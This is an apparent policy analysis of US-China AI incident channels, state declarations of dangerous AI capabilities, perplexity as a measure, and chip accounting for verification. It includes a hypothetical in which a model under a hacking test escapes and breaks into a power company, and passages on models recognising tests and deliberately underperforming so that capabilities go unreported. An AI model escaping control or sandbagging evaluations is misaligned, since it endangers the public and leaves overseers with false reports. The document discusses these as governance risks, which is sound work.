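An agreement to set up a channel did not mean that the channel existed. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the two sides had agreed to establish a direct line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Phoenix Television's report of the speech, *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), describes the channel as something the United States hoped to build with China. Xinhua's report, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady,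 constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentions the wider AI dialogue but not the channel.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen the following week. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in November that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. None of these remarks explains how the incident channel would work.

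### Two texts and several descriptions

The governments did not publish a joint text. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews.com, quotes the American version, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese one:

| | White House, 25 September | China, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
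| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of them |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general. The White House said both sides had agreed to use the term, but it does not appear in China's text. The difference is probably only stylistic. Still, an official who took the American term literally might think the channel covered only the most advanced systems, while "AI incidents" could include a driverless car crash.

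More importantly, Bessent had proposed a "notification mechanism", which suggests that each side tells the other when something happens. Both official texts describe what was agreed as a "communication channel", which a government can have without ever using. Bessent returned to the stronger idea in a November speech, which Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) paraphrases as describing a way for either nation to alert the other promptly to serious incidents involving its own models. China's text doesn't limit the channel to such incidents or mention promptness.

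The public statements leave most of the practical questions open:

| Question | What officials had said by mid-November |
|---|---|
| Which incidents count? | Those that could affect national security (Bessent, September), "SI" or "AI" incidents (the official texts), or serious incidents involving a country's own models (Bessent, November) |
| Who sends and receives warnings? | Nothing |
| How soon must a warning arrive? | Promptly, according to Bessent, with no number of hours |
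| What must it contain? | Nothing |
| Must the other side answer? | Nothing |

*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) pointed out the first and fourth gaps the day after the fact sheet appeared. Both were still open on 17 November, when *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) added that nobody had said who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert.

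Staffing the channel may be harder than it looks, because economic officials did the negotiating. Caixin's *贝森特称美方提议建立中美AI安全通报机制 将提请峰会考虑* (2026) names a vice premier, a trade negotiator and a deputy finance minister on the Chinese side, and Bessent and the US trade representative on the American side. These officials can reach their presidents, but their ministries do not normally investigate computer break-ins around the clock.

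Even the loosely worded nuclear accident convention specifies what kinds of accident it covers. But governments wrote it after learning from Chernobyl what they needed to know. The United States and China have set up their channel before any AI accident on that scale, and they may find it easier to start with a vague agreement and add rules later. Until they add those rules, an outsider cannot say that either government has broken its promise, because no specific failure to report would violate it.

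### Unanswered calls and useful warnings

The United States and China already have several crisis lines. They set up one between their presidents in 1998 and one between their defense ministries in 2008, and they also have one for avoiding collisions in space. War on the Rocks argues that Beijing rarely uses such lines when a crisis breaks out, and three cases support this.

In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The United States said it had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav military office. President Bill Clinton tried to call President Jiang Zemin to report the mistake and apologize, but Jiang did not take the call for about a week. Many Chinese people still doubt that the bombing was an accident.

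On 1 April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and the Americans made an emergency landing on the island, where China held the 24 crew members for 11 days. In the first hours, American officials called Chinese officials they knew, but nobody answered. The defense ministries had no direct line at the time, so the case is better evidence of Chinese officials' reluctance to speak before their leaders had settled a position than of equipment failure.

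The United States and China already had a hotline in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked within hours to speak to China's defense minister, who declined. China's defense ministry later said the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

China's earlier silence about the balloon is more relevant to AI. The balloon entered American airspace on 28 January, and the United States announced it on 2 February. The next day China said it was a civilian weather airship that the wind had blown off course. American officials called it a spy balloon, though some later told reporters that wind might have changed its route. If China had lost control of it, a private warning on the first day would have made the explanation much easier to believe. Because China spoke only after the United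 States had gone public, its explanation looked like an excuse, even if it was true. A government that waits to admit that an AI model has escaped from a test could expect the same reaction.

China has warned the United States in other circumstances. It gave advance notice of a long-range missile test over the Pacific in September 2024, which the Pentagon welcomed. In October 2025 a NASA official, Alvin Drew, said China's space agency had contacted NASA for the first time about a possible collision between satellites and had offered to move its own. In both cases the subject was narrow and technical, China was not admitting a mistake, and the warning came before anyone was harmed.

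In an interview in the Institute for Security and Technology's *CATALINK China* (2024), Zhao says that China typically prefers private, direct messages when it is genuinely worried about escalation. It might therefore use a confidential AI channel more readily than a public register. However, outsiders would not know how many warnings either side had sent, how late they were or whether they were true.

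It is also hard to say how much crisis lines help in general. The Soviet Union and the United States agreed on theirs in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when the Soviet ambassador had relied on a telegraph messenger to carry urgent messages, as Lawfare recounts. Leaders used the line during the 1967 Middle East war and later crises. But *Call Me Maybe*, an investigation by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, found a clear argument that hotlines should work and little empirical evidence that they do. There have been few crises to study, and we can't know how they would have gone without a hotline.

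### Designs for a channel that states would use

In 1971, the United States and Soviet Union went beyond a telephone line and agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and could create a risk of war. This is close to what an AI incident agreement would need, because it obliges a state to report on itself and covers unexplained events, so the state can't wait until it understands the cause.

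From 1987 they also gave the job to permanent offices, a Nuclear Risk Reduction Center in each country with staff on duty at all hours. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centers' work to serious computer security incidents. According to the statement announcing this, which the American Presidency Project reproduces, the American staff work in the State Department and the Russian staff in the defense ministry, and the link is a way to make formal inquiries. A government could use it to ask about an attack that seemed to come from the other country without first accusing anyone.

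The centers have also had regular practice. The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notifications under their New START nuclear treaty between 2011 and 2023, nearly all about routine matters such as the movement of missiles. An office that handles several messages a day is likely to have someone on duty when an urgent one arrives. An AI channel might go years without a serious incident, so it would need regular test messages or regular reports about minor matters.

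The sender also has to be sure that a warning reaches the right people. Norway told Russia weeks in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995, but the notice never reached Russia's radar operators. They thought the rocket might be an American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Delivery to a foreign ministry is therefore a poor test of whether a notification worked.

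Proposals for the current channel focus on what the two sides should agree on beforehand. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argues in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the countries lack shared criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond, so one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that American officials also planned to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. Laboratories might find problems faster than officials, but they compete with each other, and a Chinese company probably could not send security information to an American rival without its government's consent.

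The outbreak rules, with their short list of diseases and four questions for everything else, offer a model for deciding which incidents need an international warning. An AI version might always require a warning when a model enters a computer network in the other country without permission, or keeps running where its developer cannot stop it. For other incidents, officials could ask:

- Has it caused serious harm, or could it soon do so?
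- Did the model behave in a way its developer did not expect?
- Could the harm spread to the other country?
- Could the other country mistake it for a deliberate attack?

Two yes answers would require a warning. The last question matters more for AI than for disease, because armies and spies also break into networks. Under this test, bad medical advice from an American chatbot to Americans would not normally require a warning, but a break-in at a Chinese hospital would, even if no patient was harmed.

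### A hypothetical break-in at a power company

Suppose the two governments have adopted that test, staffed an office in each capital, and promised to acknowledge any question within two hours. An American developer is measuring how well a new model can hack. A mistake in the setup gives the model internet access, and it breaks into a power company in southern China.

| Hours after the break-in | Event |
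|---|---|
| 0 | The model enters the company's network and disables some office computers. Nobody loses power |
| 10 | The company finds the intruder and traces it to rented servers in Virginia |
| 14 | China asks the United States through the channel what is happening |
| 15 | The American duty officer acknowledges the question and has officials ask the server company who rented the machines |
| 36 | The server company's answer leads officials to the developer, which finds the test and stops the model |
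| 40 | The United States sends its first notice |

The break-in is on the list of incidents that always require a warning, so the American officials don't need to debate the four questions. In their first notice, they say that a private company's model broke in during a test and that the company has stopped it. They also list the internet addresses China should block and say the company is still checking whether the model reached other Chinese networks. They don't explain why the model behaved as it did, because working that out can take weeks, as it did for Anthropic and AISI.

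For the first 36 hours, China knows more than the United States does, and the American government has nothing to report because the developer has not noticed anything. A duty to answer questions could prevent a serious mistake during that time, even though a duty to warn would achieve nothing. If nobody replied at hour 15, Chinese officials would see an intruder on American servers and an American government that refused to talk about it.

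The duty officer can't honestly promise that the United States is not behind the attack, because intelligence agencies would not tell that office about a secret operation, and Chinese officials would know this. The notice at hour 40 can be much more convincing if it includes extracts from the developer's records, since the power company can compare them with the traces the intruder left in the company's systems. A government passing off a real attack as an accident would have to invent records that matched those traces.

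The United States sent the notice 40 hours after the break-in, 26 hours after China's question and four hours after the developer found the cause. Without the channel, the wait could be far longer, because California's law can give a developer 15 days to notify even a state office.

### Reasons to warn the other side

Both governments face threats from groups that neither controls. If thieves stole a powerful model's weights from a company in California, they could use them against a bank in Shanghai as easily as one in New York. A US warning would let China prepare, and the United States could hope for a warning in return if thieves robbed a company in Hangzhou. At the September summit Xi proposed that the two sides "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI". The two governments would probably be most candid about stolen or misused models, because the one reporting can present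 its country as a victim.

Accidents are more embarrassing, but a government may still prefer to admit one than to have the other side think it attacked on purpose. How much this might matter can be illustrated with the reporting-choice model. In the original example, with a reporting cost C of 10, a reward R of 2 and a penalty P of 20, a state reported only if the chance of discovery exceeded 0.4. Suppose that a state that stays silent faces a 20% chance of retaliation, which would mean a loss of 50, and that an early admission cuts this chance to 5%. Admitting the accident then reduces the expected loss by 0.15 × 50, or 7.5. This raises R to 9.5, so the state now reports if the chance of discovery exceeds 0.025.

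The numbers are invented, and the result depends on the other side believing the admission. After the Belgrade bombing, an apology did little to persuade China. The Washington Times (2020) also describes fears among American military and intelligence officials that new crisis lines with China could be used for deception. A state that had deliberately attacked a network could falsely blame a runaway model, and a government that expected this trick would trust honest reports less.

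### Reasons to stay silent

A useful warning may have to reveal what a model can do. To explain how its model got into a Chinese power company's systems, the United States might have to describe a software flaw that its own spies want to keep using. China would also learn roughly how capable the American model was. If this doubled the state's loss from reporting, from 10 to 20 in the example above, the state would report only if the chance of discovery exceeded 0.525, even with the benefit of avoiding retaliation. Governments could reduce this loss by agreeing that a first notice need only include the names of the affected systems and how to protect them.

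China has a particular reason to be cautious about reporting a dangerous AI accident. The United States restricts its access to advanced AI chips, and a report could give American politicians an argument for tighter restrictions. Stanciuc reports that the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, kept chip export controls out of the September talks, although China has consistently wanted to discuss them. The American negotiators therefore could not offer to relax the controls in return for a candid report, or promise that one would not lead to new controls. South Africa faced travel bans after it reported Omicron, and China could expect worse from a rival.

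American officials have to worry about blame at home. Trump has called fears of an AI catastrophe a "sick conspiracy" meant to help China catch up, and Chinese state-backed media have accused the head of Anthropic of fearmongering to keep America ahead. After such statements, an official in either capital who sent a frank warning could appear to be helping the other side, and an official who received one might suspect a trick to slow down their own country's AI companies.

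A government that wants to report an incident could also fail to do so because its bureaucracy is unprepared. A warning from China might need approval from several ministries and the party leadership, and the Wuhan outbreak showed how long Chinese officials can wait for permission to speak. In the United States, the developer might first tell a state-level agency that has no link to the channel. An inexpensive remedy is for each government to decide before an incident who may send a first notice without asking anyone else.

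### The Kimi case

A foreign company may notice an incident before the developer's own government does. For example, an American company reported that one of the Kimi models, made by the Beijing developer Moonshot AI, had sent it sensitive Chinese data. The evidence was therefore in the United States, while the developer and the people with most reason to worry about the data were in China.

As Bessent described the channel in November, each country warns the other about its own models. China would therefore have been responsible for any warning about Kimi, although the Americans already had the data and the Chinese government may not have known the data was missing. A better rule would let each side also report what it observes about the other's models, much as states already tell WHO about infected travelers from abroad.

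The United States would not always want to send such a report. Its intelligence agencies might prefer to study the data quietly, and politicians might prefer to publicize the leak as proof that Chinese models are unsafe. By reporting privately, the United States would give up both advantages. But such a report would be much easier to send than an admission of an American accident, and China could check it against Moonshot's records. Such reports might be the easiest way for the two governments to find out whether anyone responds to messages on the channel.

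## Proposals for states to declare dangerous AI capabilities

The US-China channel is for incidents, so if a developer in either country found that its new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, neither government would have an obvious duty to mention it. Capability declarations would cover such cases by having each state tell others which frontier models its developers had, what dangerous things those models could do and what safeguards were in place.

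### Who would report to whom

Most proposals of this kind make companies responsible for reporting. In 2023 OpenAI and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab published the results of a workshop on confidence-building measures for AI. Participants discussed crisis hotlines, incident sharing, published descriptions of models, labels for AI-made content, joint testing, and shared datasets and evaluations. Governments would run the hotlines, but developers would have to supply the information for most of the other measures.

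*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists in detail what developers might report to governments. Their reports would describe current and planned training runs, including the computing power, data and training methods. They would also cover test results, near misses, safeguards, and any evidence that a model can deceive people, carry out cyberattacks or help develop weapons. A state could compile a declaration from these reports, and would have little to declare without them. A 2023 executive order by President Joe Biden required American developers to report some of this information, but Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

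Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, propose a "conditional" treaty. Developers that trained a model with more than a set amount of computing power would have to undergo audits of the model, their security and their management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable. The treaty therefore relies mainly on audits, but someone, most obviously the developer's own government, would still have to tell the network which training runs had passed the threshold.

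The threshold would determine which models states declared to the network. Earlier proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, while the laws of California and New York use 10²⁶ (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶, and many with far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心. Some of those models were the most capable in the world when they were released. A state required to declare only models above 10²⁶ could leave out such models without breaking any rule.

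Other proposals start from red lines, things that no AI system should be allowed to do. In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a group of Chinese and Western scientists, called for national authorities to agree on registration and disclosure rules for models. In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. Red lines could make honest declarations less likely, because a state that reports that a model has crossed one is admitting to a violation. It has a reason to hide the crossing, as the Soviet Union had with its weapons program. A state can more easily report crossing a threshold that only triggers extra safeguards, because it can then describe those safeguards.

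### What developers have volunteered so far

The largest voluntary scheme is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima process, which the G7 group of rich democracies began in 2023. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, opened the framework on 7 February 2025, when 13 companies had promised to file. Twenty organizations had filed by the time the OECD analyzed the first reports that September. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as several telecommunications companies that are not frontier developers. Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese developers had not filed.

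Nobody can calculate a participation rate for the whole framework, because there is no list of who ought to report. Of the five big American developers of frontier models (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI), three participated. Most of the questions are about how an organization manages risk, so a developer can answer all of them without stating what any particular model can do. The OECD publishes the answers but does not verify them.

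Promises to warn governments are rarer. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute looked for commitments to notify a government when a model crosses a danger threshold, and found them at two of the same five developers:

| Developer | Promise |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | To notify a US government body if a model needs more than its second level of protections |
| Google DeepMind | To "aim to share relevant information" with governments if a model reaches a critical capability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
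| OpenAI, Meta, xAI | None found |

Google DeepMind's promise would not apply if the company believed its safeguards had dealt with the risk, so a government might never hear of a dangerous capability the company considered under control. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, told the institute that it had set up a 24-hour procedure for contacting government agencies about particular risks, such as biological or cyber threats. None of these promises involves telling a foreign government.

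Six American companies signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

### Why a capability is harder to declare than a laboratory

Developers have to infer an AI model's capabilities from tests, whereas a laboratory has a physical location and an accident usually leaves damage. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test for biological weapons in which novices attempt a simulation of the main steps of an attack, some with access to the model and some without. The developer measures how much access raises their success rate. Developers set in advance the level that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards.

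Suppose the threshold is a rise of 20 percentage points in novices' success rate, and a developer tests 20 novices in each group. Two succeed without the model (10%) and five succeed with it (25%). The measured rise is 15 points, which is below the threshold. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −8 to +38 points, so the model might not help novices at all, or it might be well over the threshold. To narrow the margin to 5 points either way, the developer would need about 430 people in each group.

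When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons, so it applied stronger protections as a precaution. A declaration that allowed only "yes" or "no" would have forced the US government to claim more certainty than anyone had.

A precise result can also mislead. Scholefield and colleagues cite an argument that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, but that a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. For example, answering questions about biology is much easier than helping an amateur build a weapon. Even a failure is reassuring only if the testers tried hard enough, because small changes in the wording of their requests can alter the result considerably. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about an earlier Anthropic model, warns that outside testers with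 limited access may fail to draw out a dangerous ability that users later find with more time and better methods. A model can therefore become more dangerous after its release even if its developer does not change it.

Some models can also tell when they are being tested. Anthropic compared four recent Claude models in an automated audit of misbehavior, where a lower score is better. Fable 5.2, the most capable, scored 2.67, and Haiku 5.5, the least capable, scored 3.19. But Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better than it would outside a test. In a capability test, a model with this awareness could deliberately do badly, and its developer might then report in good faith that it lacked the capability.

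Even honest states would therefore often file false declarations. Suppose, hypothetically, that tests catch each dangerous capability independently with 80% probability, and that a state's models have five. The state would have a 0.8⁵, or about 33%, chance of finding and declaring all five. About two in three honest states in this example would file an incomplete declaration, so an omission would be weak evidence of deceit, much like the gaps in Iraq's weapons accounts.

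### Perplexity as a common yardstick

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that does not require testers to guess which dangers to look for. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The developer looks up the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next, takes the negative natural logarithm of each, and averages the results. With invented probabilities for two models:

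| Next word | Older model: probability | −ln | Newer model: probability | −ln |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.6 | 0.51 |
| like | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| chocolate | 0.2 | 1.61 | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| Average | | 1.07 | | 0.80 |

The average is called log-perplexity, or loss, and a lower number means better predictions. Perplexity is *e* raised to the log-perplexity. The older model's perplexity is about 2.9, which means each prediction was about as uncertain as a choice among three equally likely words.

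OpenAI published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models, measured on code from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models reach a log-perplexity of 0.70 to 0.68, though he does not know what they will be. He proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a set milestone.

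OpenAI's best internal model was already at 0.732 in November. If the recent pace continues, the company will reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after four months. A state that declared its models once a year could pass through the whole range between declarations.

Pachocki's proposal is for companies, but a state could put the same number in a declaration. Developers can measure it early, before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models practice tasks and are rewarded for doing them well. That timing is also the number's main weakness. Kaplan (2026) replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, with Anthropic's own figures and three objections.

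Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, objected first that perplexity misses everything a model gains from reinforcement learning. He compared OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's capability score, which combines many tests:

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. The problem extends beyond these four models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. A state that declared only perplexity would have reported almost no progress in that time.

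Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress perplexity misses, using reasoning models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose about half as fast as it did at the frontier of downloadable reasoning models (52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%). If that also holds for the leading companies' closed models, which is uncertain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

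Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its model look worse by raising its perplexity, for example through changes to the last part of training that do not weaken the finished product. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so this would cost the developer almost nothing. A government that wanted its developers to look less advanced could have them do the same, and investigators would struggle to prove that an odd training choice was deliberate.

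The third objection is that a limit on the first stage of training would push developers to rely more on the second. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that the company has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also cites the audit scores as early evidence that models with a stronger first stage behave better. This objection applies much more to limits than to declarations, because a state that only has to report a number gives its developers less reason to change how they train.

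Different developers' numbers are also hard to compare. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Anthropic's models split each word into many more tokens, as Davidmanheim (2026) notes in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with negative logarithms that add up to 120. If one splits the passage into 150 tokens and the other into 200, the first averages 0.8 and the second 0.6. Dividing by the number of letters instead would remove this difference, but both developers would also have to use the same test text. OpenAI used its own private code, which it could hardly give to a foreign government. Even with a shared text, lower perplexity would not guarantee a more accurate model. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that perplexity also depends on how confident each model is.

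Perplexity would therefore work best as one entry among several, to show how fast each developer's models are changing. Kaplan suggests also tracking what models can do after all their training, how well they evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) would likewise give as much attention to progress in monitoring and AI's share of the work of developing new models as to the usual performance measures.

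### A declaration for an imaginary state

Imagine a state with two frontier developers, Alder and Birch. It describes its position on 31 December in a one-page form due the following April:

| Entry | What the state declares | Could it know? | Could it hide the truth? | Could it be wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Alder and Birch | Yes | With difficulty, as both are well known | Yes, if a small developer has escaped notice |
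| Models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations | Four | Only from the developers | Yes | Yes, if the developers count differently |
| Unreleased models in use inside companies | One, at Alder | Only from Alder | Easily | Yes, if Alder forgets a test version |
| Cyberattack threshold | Crossed by Alder's unreleased model | From Alder's tests | Yes | Unlikely, because the model succeeded in the test |
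| Biological weapons threshold | Not crossed | From both developers' tests | Yes | Very easily |
| Evading human monitoring | Not observed | From both developers' tests | Yes | Very easily, if a model recognizes the test |
| Fall in log-perplexity since last year | Alder 0.05, Birch 0.02 | Only from the developers | Yes, at little cost | Yes, if a model saw the test text in training |
| Security of model weights | Both meet the national standard | Yes, if officials inspect | Yes | Yes, if nobody has noticed a theft |
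| Military and intelligence models | Nothing to declare | Yes, if those agencies tell the officials who fill in the form | Very easily | Yes, if they don't |

The state depends on Alder and Birch for most of the entries. Even the count of models is uncertain, because experts disagree about whether to include the computing power that developers use after the first stage of training.

The "yes" on cyberattacks is more reliable than either "no". A model that has broken into a test network can clearly do so, and a state has little reason to invent a danger, except to boast. The "no" on biological weapons rests partly on Birch's test of 40 novices, described earlier. In July, three months after the state files, a university team gives Birch's model better planning software and measures a rise of 30 points. The model already had this capability when the state signed the declaration, so the declaration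 was false, though nobody had lied. If the state also has a secret military model, its last entry is a lie, but readers abroad can't tell from the form which error is a lie and which is an honest mistake.

The state could avoid the honest error by declaring the test and its results instead of the conclusion. It could report that Birch tested 20 novices in each group in October, without outside software, and that 10% succeeded without the model and 25% with it. This report would still be true after the university's discovery, and readers could see how small the test was. The form should also allow "cannot rule out" and "not tested" as answers. A state with many untested models would then have to admit it, instead of hiding the lack of testing by answering "not crossed".

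### Whether declarations help rivals

Governments may object that rivals could learn from a declaration where they need to catch up and what to steal. From the form above, a foreign intelligence service would learn that Alder has an unreleased model that is good at hacking, and which company to target. Pachocki acknowledged a milder version of this problem when he wrote that OpenAI's figures give "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand". He thought shared safety measures were urgent enough to justify it, but a government that sees AI as a military advantage may not agree.

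One reply is to report totals for the whole country. This would work poorly for a state with two developers. If it declared that one of them had crossed the cyberattack threshold, the other would know which one it was, and foreign spies would have only two companies to search. Totals hide more in the United States or China, which have more developers.

States could also restrict who reads the declaration. Under Kolt and colleagues' proposal, only governments would see the details of how developers train their models. Other developers would receive information about risks and safeguards, and only if they contributed their own. This protects a company from its commercial rivals, but when states declare to each other, the rivals are the ones receiving the declaration. The biological weapons returns that only member states can read have the same limitation. Restricted circulation would still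 keep the declaration away from criminals and from states outside the agreement.

A state could also report only whether a model has crossed each threshold, without giving scores or methods. This seems the best of the three replies, because a yes-or-no answer doesn't show a rival how to build the same capability. The rival would still learn roughly when the state reached each level, which might prompt it to speed up its own work. It would also learn less about the danger, because a model just over the threshold and one far beyond it would get the same answer. Declaring the details of each test, as Birch's state might, would make the answers more informative but give up some of the protection against copying.

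The objection is weak for released models, since a foreign government can usually buy access to one and try it. It is much stronger for unreleased models, which other states know least about. In August 2026, Anthropic had an internal model with a log-perplexity of 0.238, almost the same as the 0.237 of Fable 5.2, which was also still unreleased. By November, Anthropic's best internal model scored 186.3 for capability, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2. A declaration limited to released models would have omitted that internal model.

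Anthropic published those figures, and OpenAI had published its own less than two weeks earlier, so some developers evidently think they can reveal the existence and rough strength of an unreleased model without giving away too much. Four developers, including Google and Meta, have also signed an agreement to tell one another about "capabilities of concern", though the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they use it. States could begin with the same level of detail, giving yes-or-no answers about thresholds for every model in use, released or not. They would all submit their answers on the same day so that nobody has to go first. Few governments would include their military models, so readers would have to treat "nothing to declare" about those models as no information.

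## Ways to check what a state reports about its AI

If a state declares four large models, a foreign government cannot tell from the declaration alone whether there is a fifth. But training a large model takes thousands of specialized chips, buildings to hold them, a lot of electricity and skilled staff. Outsiders can check the declaration against each of these.

### Counting chips

Inspectors could try to account for AI chips much as UNSCOM did for Iraq's growth medium. They would add up the chips that a state has made or imported, subtract those it has exported or scrapped, and compare the remainder with the chips in its declared data centers. They could then compare the declared chips with the declared training runs. If a developer had 100,000 chips and declared runs that would have used them for only one month of the year, inspectors would ask what the chips did in the other eleven. Often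 they will have been running models for customers, but the developer should have records of that too.

Checking a state's reports against accounts of its chips would reveal an omitted data center or an understated training run. No international body keeps such accounts, although much of the data for them exists because a few companies supply most of the chips. The research group Epoch AI estimates Nvidia's chip sales by dividing the company's published revenue among chip types according to their prices. It expresses totals in "H100-equivalents", each with the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022.

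Inspectors could also check domestic chip production by counting a scarce component. A shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips Huawei can produce, according to Epoch AI. If a state had enough of this memory for a million chips but declared half a million, it would have to explain the difference. This count would miss smuggled memory too.

Comparing chip imports with the chips found on site has already revealed a gap at one company. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) quotes a report that Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, while Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved where the other roughly 50,000 went. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, says the company's owners may have ties to China.

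### How smuggling and efficiency widen the error

Suppose that China had declared every AI chip it had bought legally or made by the end of 2025. That would have been about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, judging by Epoch AI's figures. The declaration would have matched the records of every legal exporter and every factory, but it would have omitted the chips that smugglers brought in despite American export controls:

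| Epoch AI's estimate | Smuggled H100-equivalents | True total | Share missing from the declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 290,000 | 1.49 million | 19% |
| Median | 660,000 | 1.86 million | 35% |
| High | 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 57% |

The range is so wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Indictments and press reports allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that such cases make up about a quarter of the total, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It made a second estimate from the number of sellers on China's gray market and how much each sells. The two methods gave medians of 530,000 and 700,000, which are close enough to be somewhat reassuring, though both methods rely heavily on journalists' reporting.

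These errors are large compared with what one secret project would need. An H100 can perform 990 trillion operations a second, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ a day if it averages 40% of that rate. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, would need about 32,500 H100s for 90 days. That is 5% of the median estimate for smuggled chips.

Better training methods make the problem worse. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a secret project could match today's 10²⁶ model with fewer and fewer chips:

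| Years from now | Operations needed | H100s needed for 90 days | As a share of 1.2 million declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,500 | 2.7% |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10,800 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 0.1% |

An account accurate to within 1% would reveal the missing chips this year but not next year. It would also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continues and old chips stay in use, about 60% of the world's AI computing power a year from now will come from chips that have not yet been sold.

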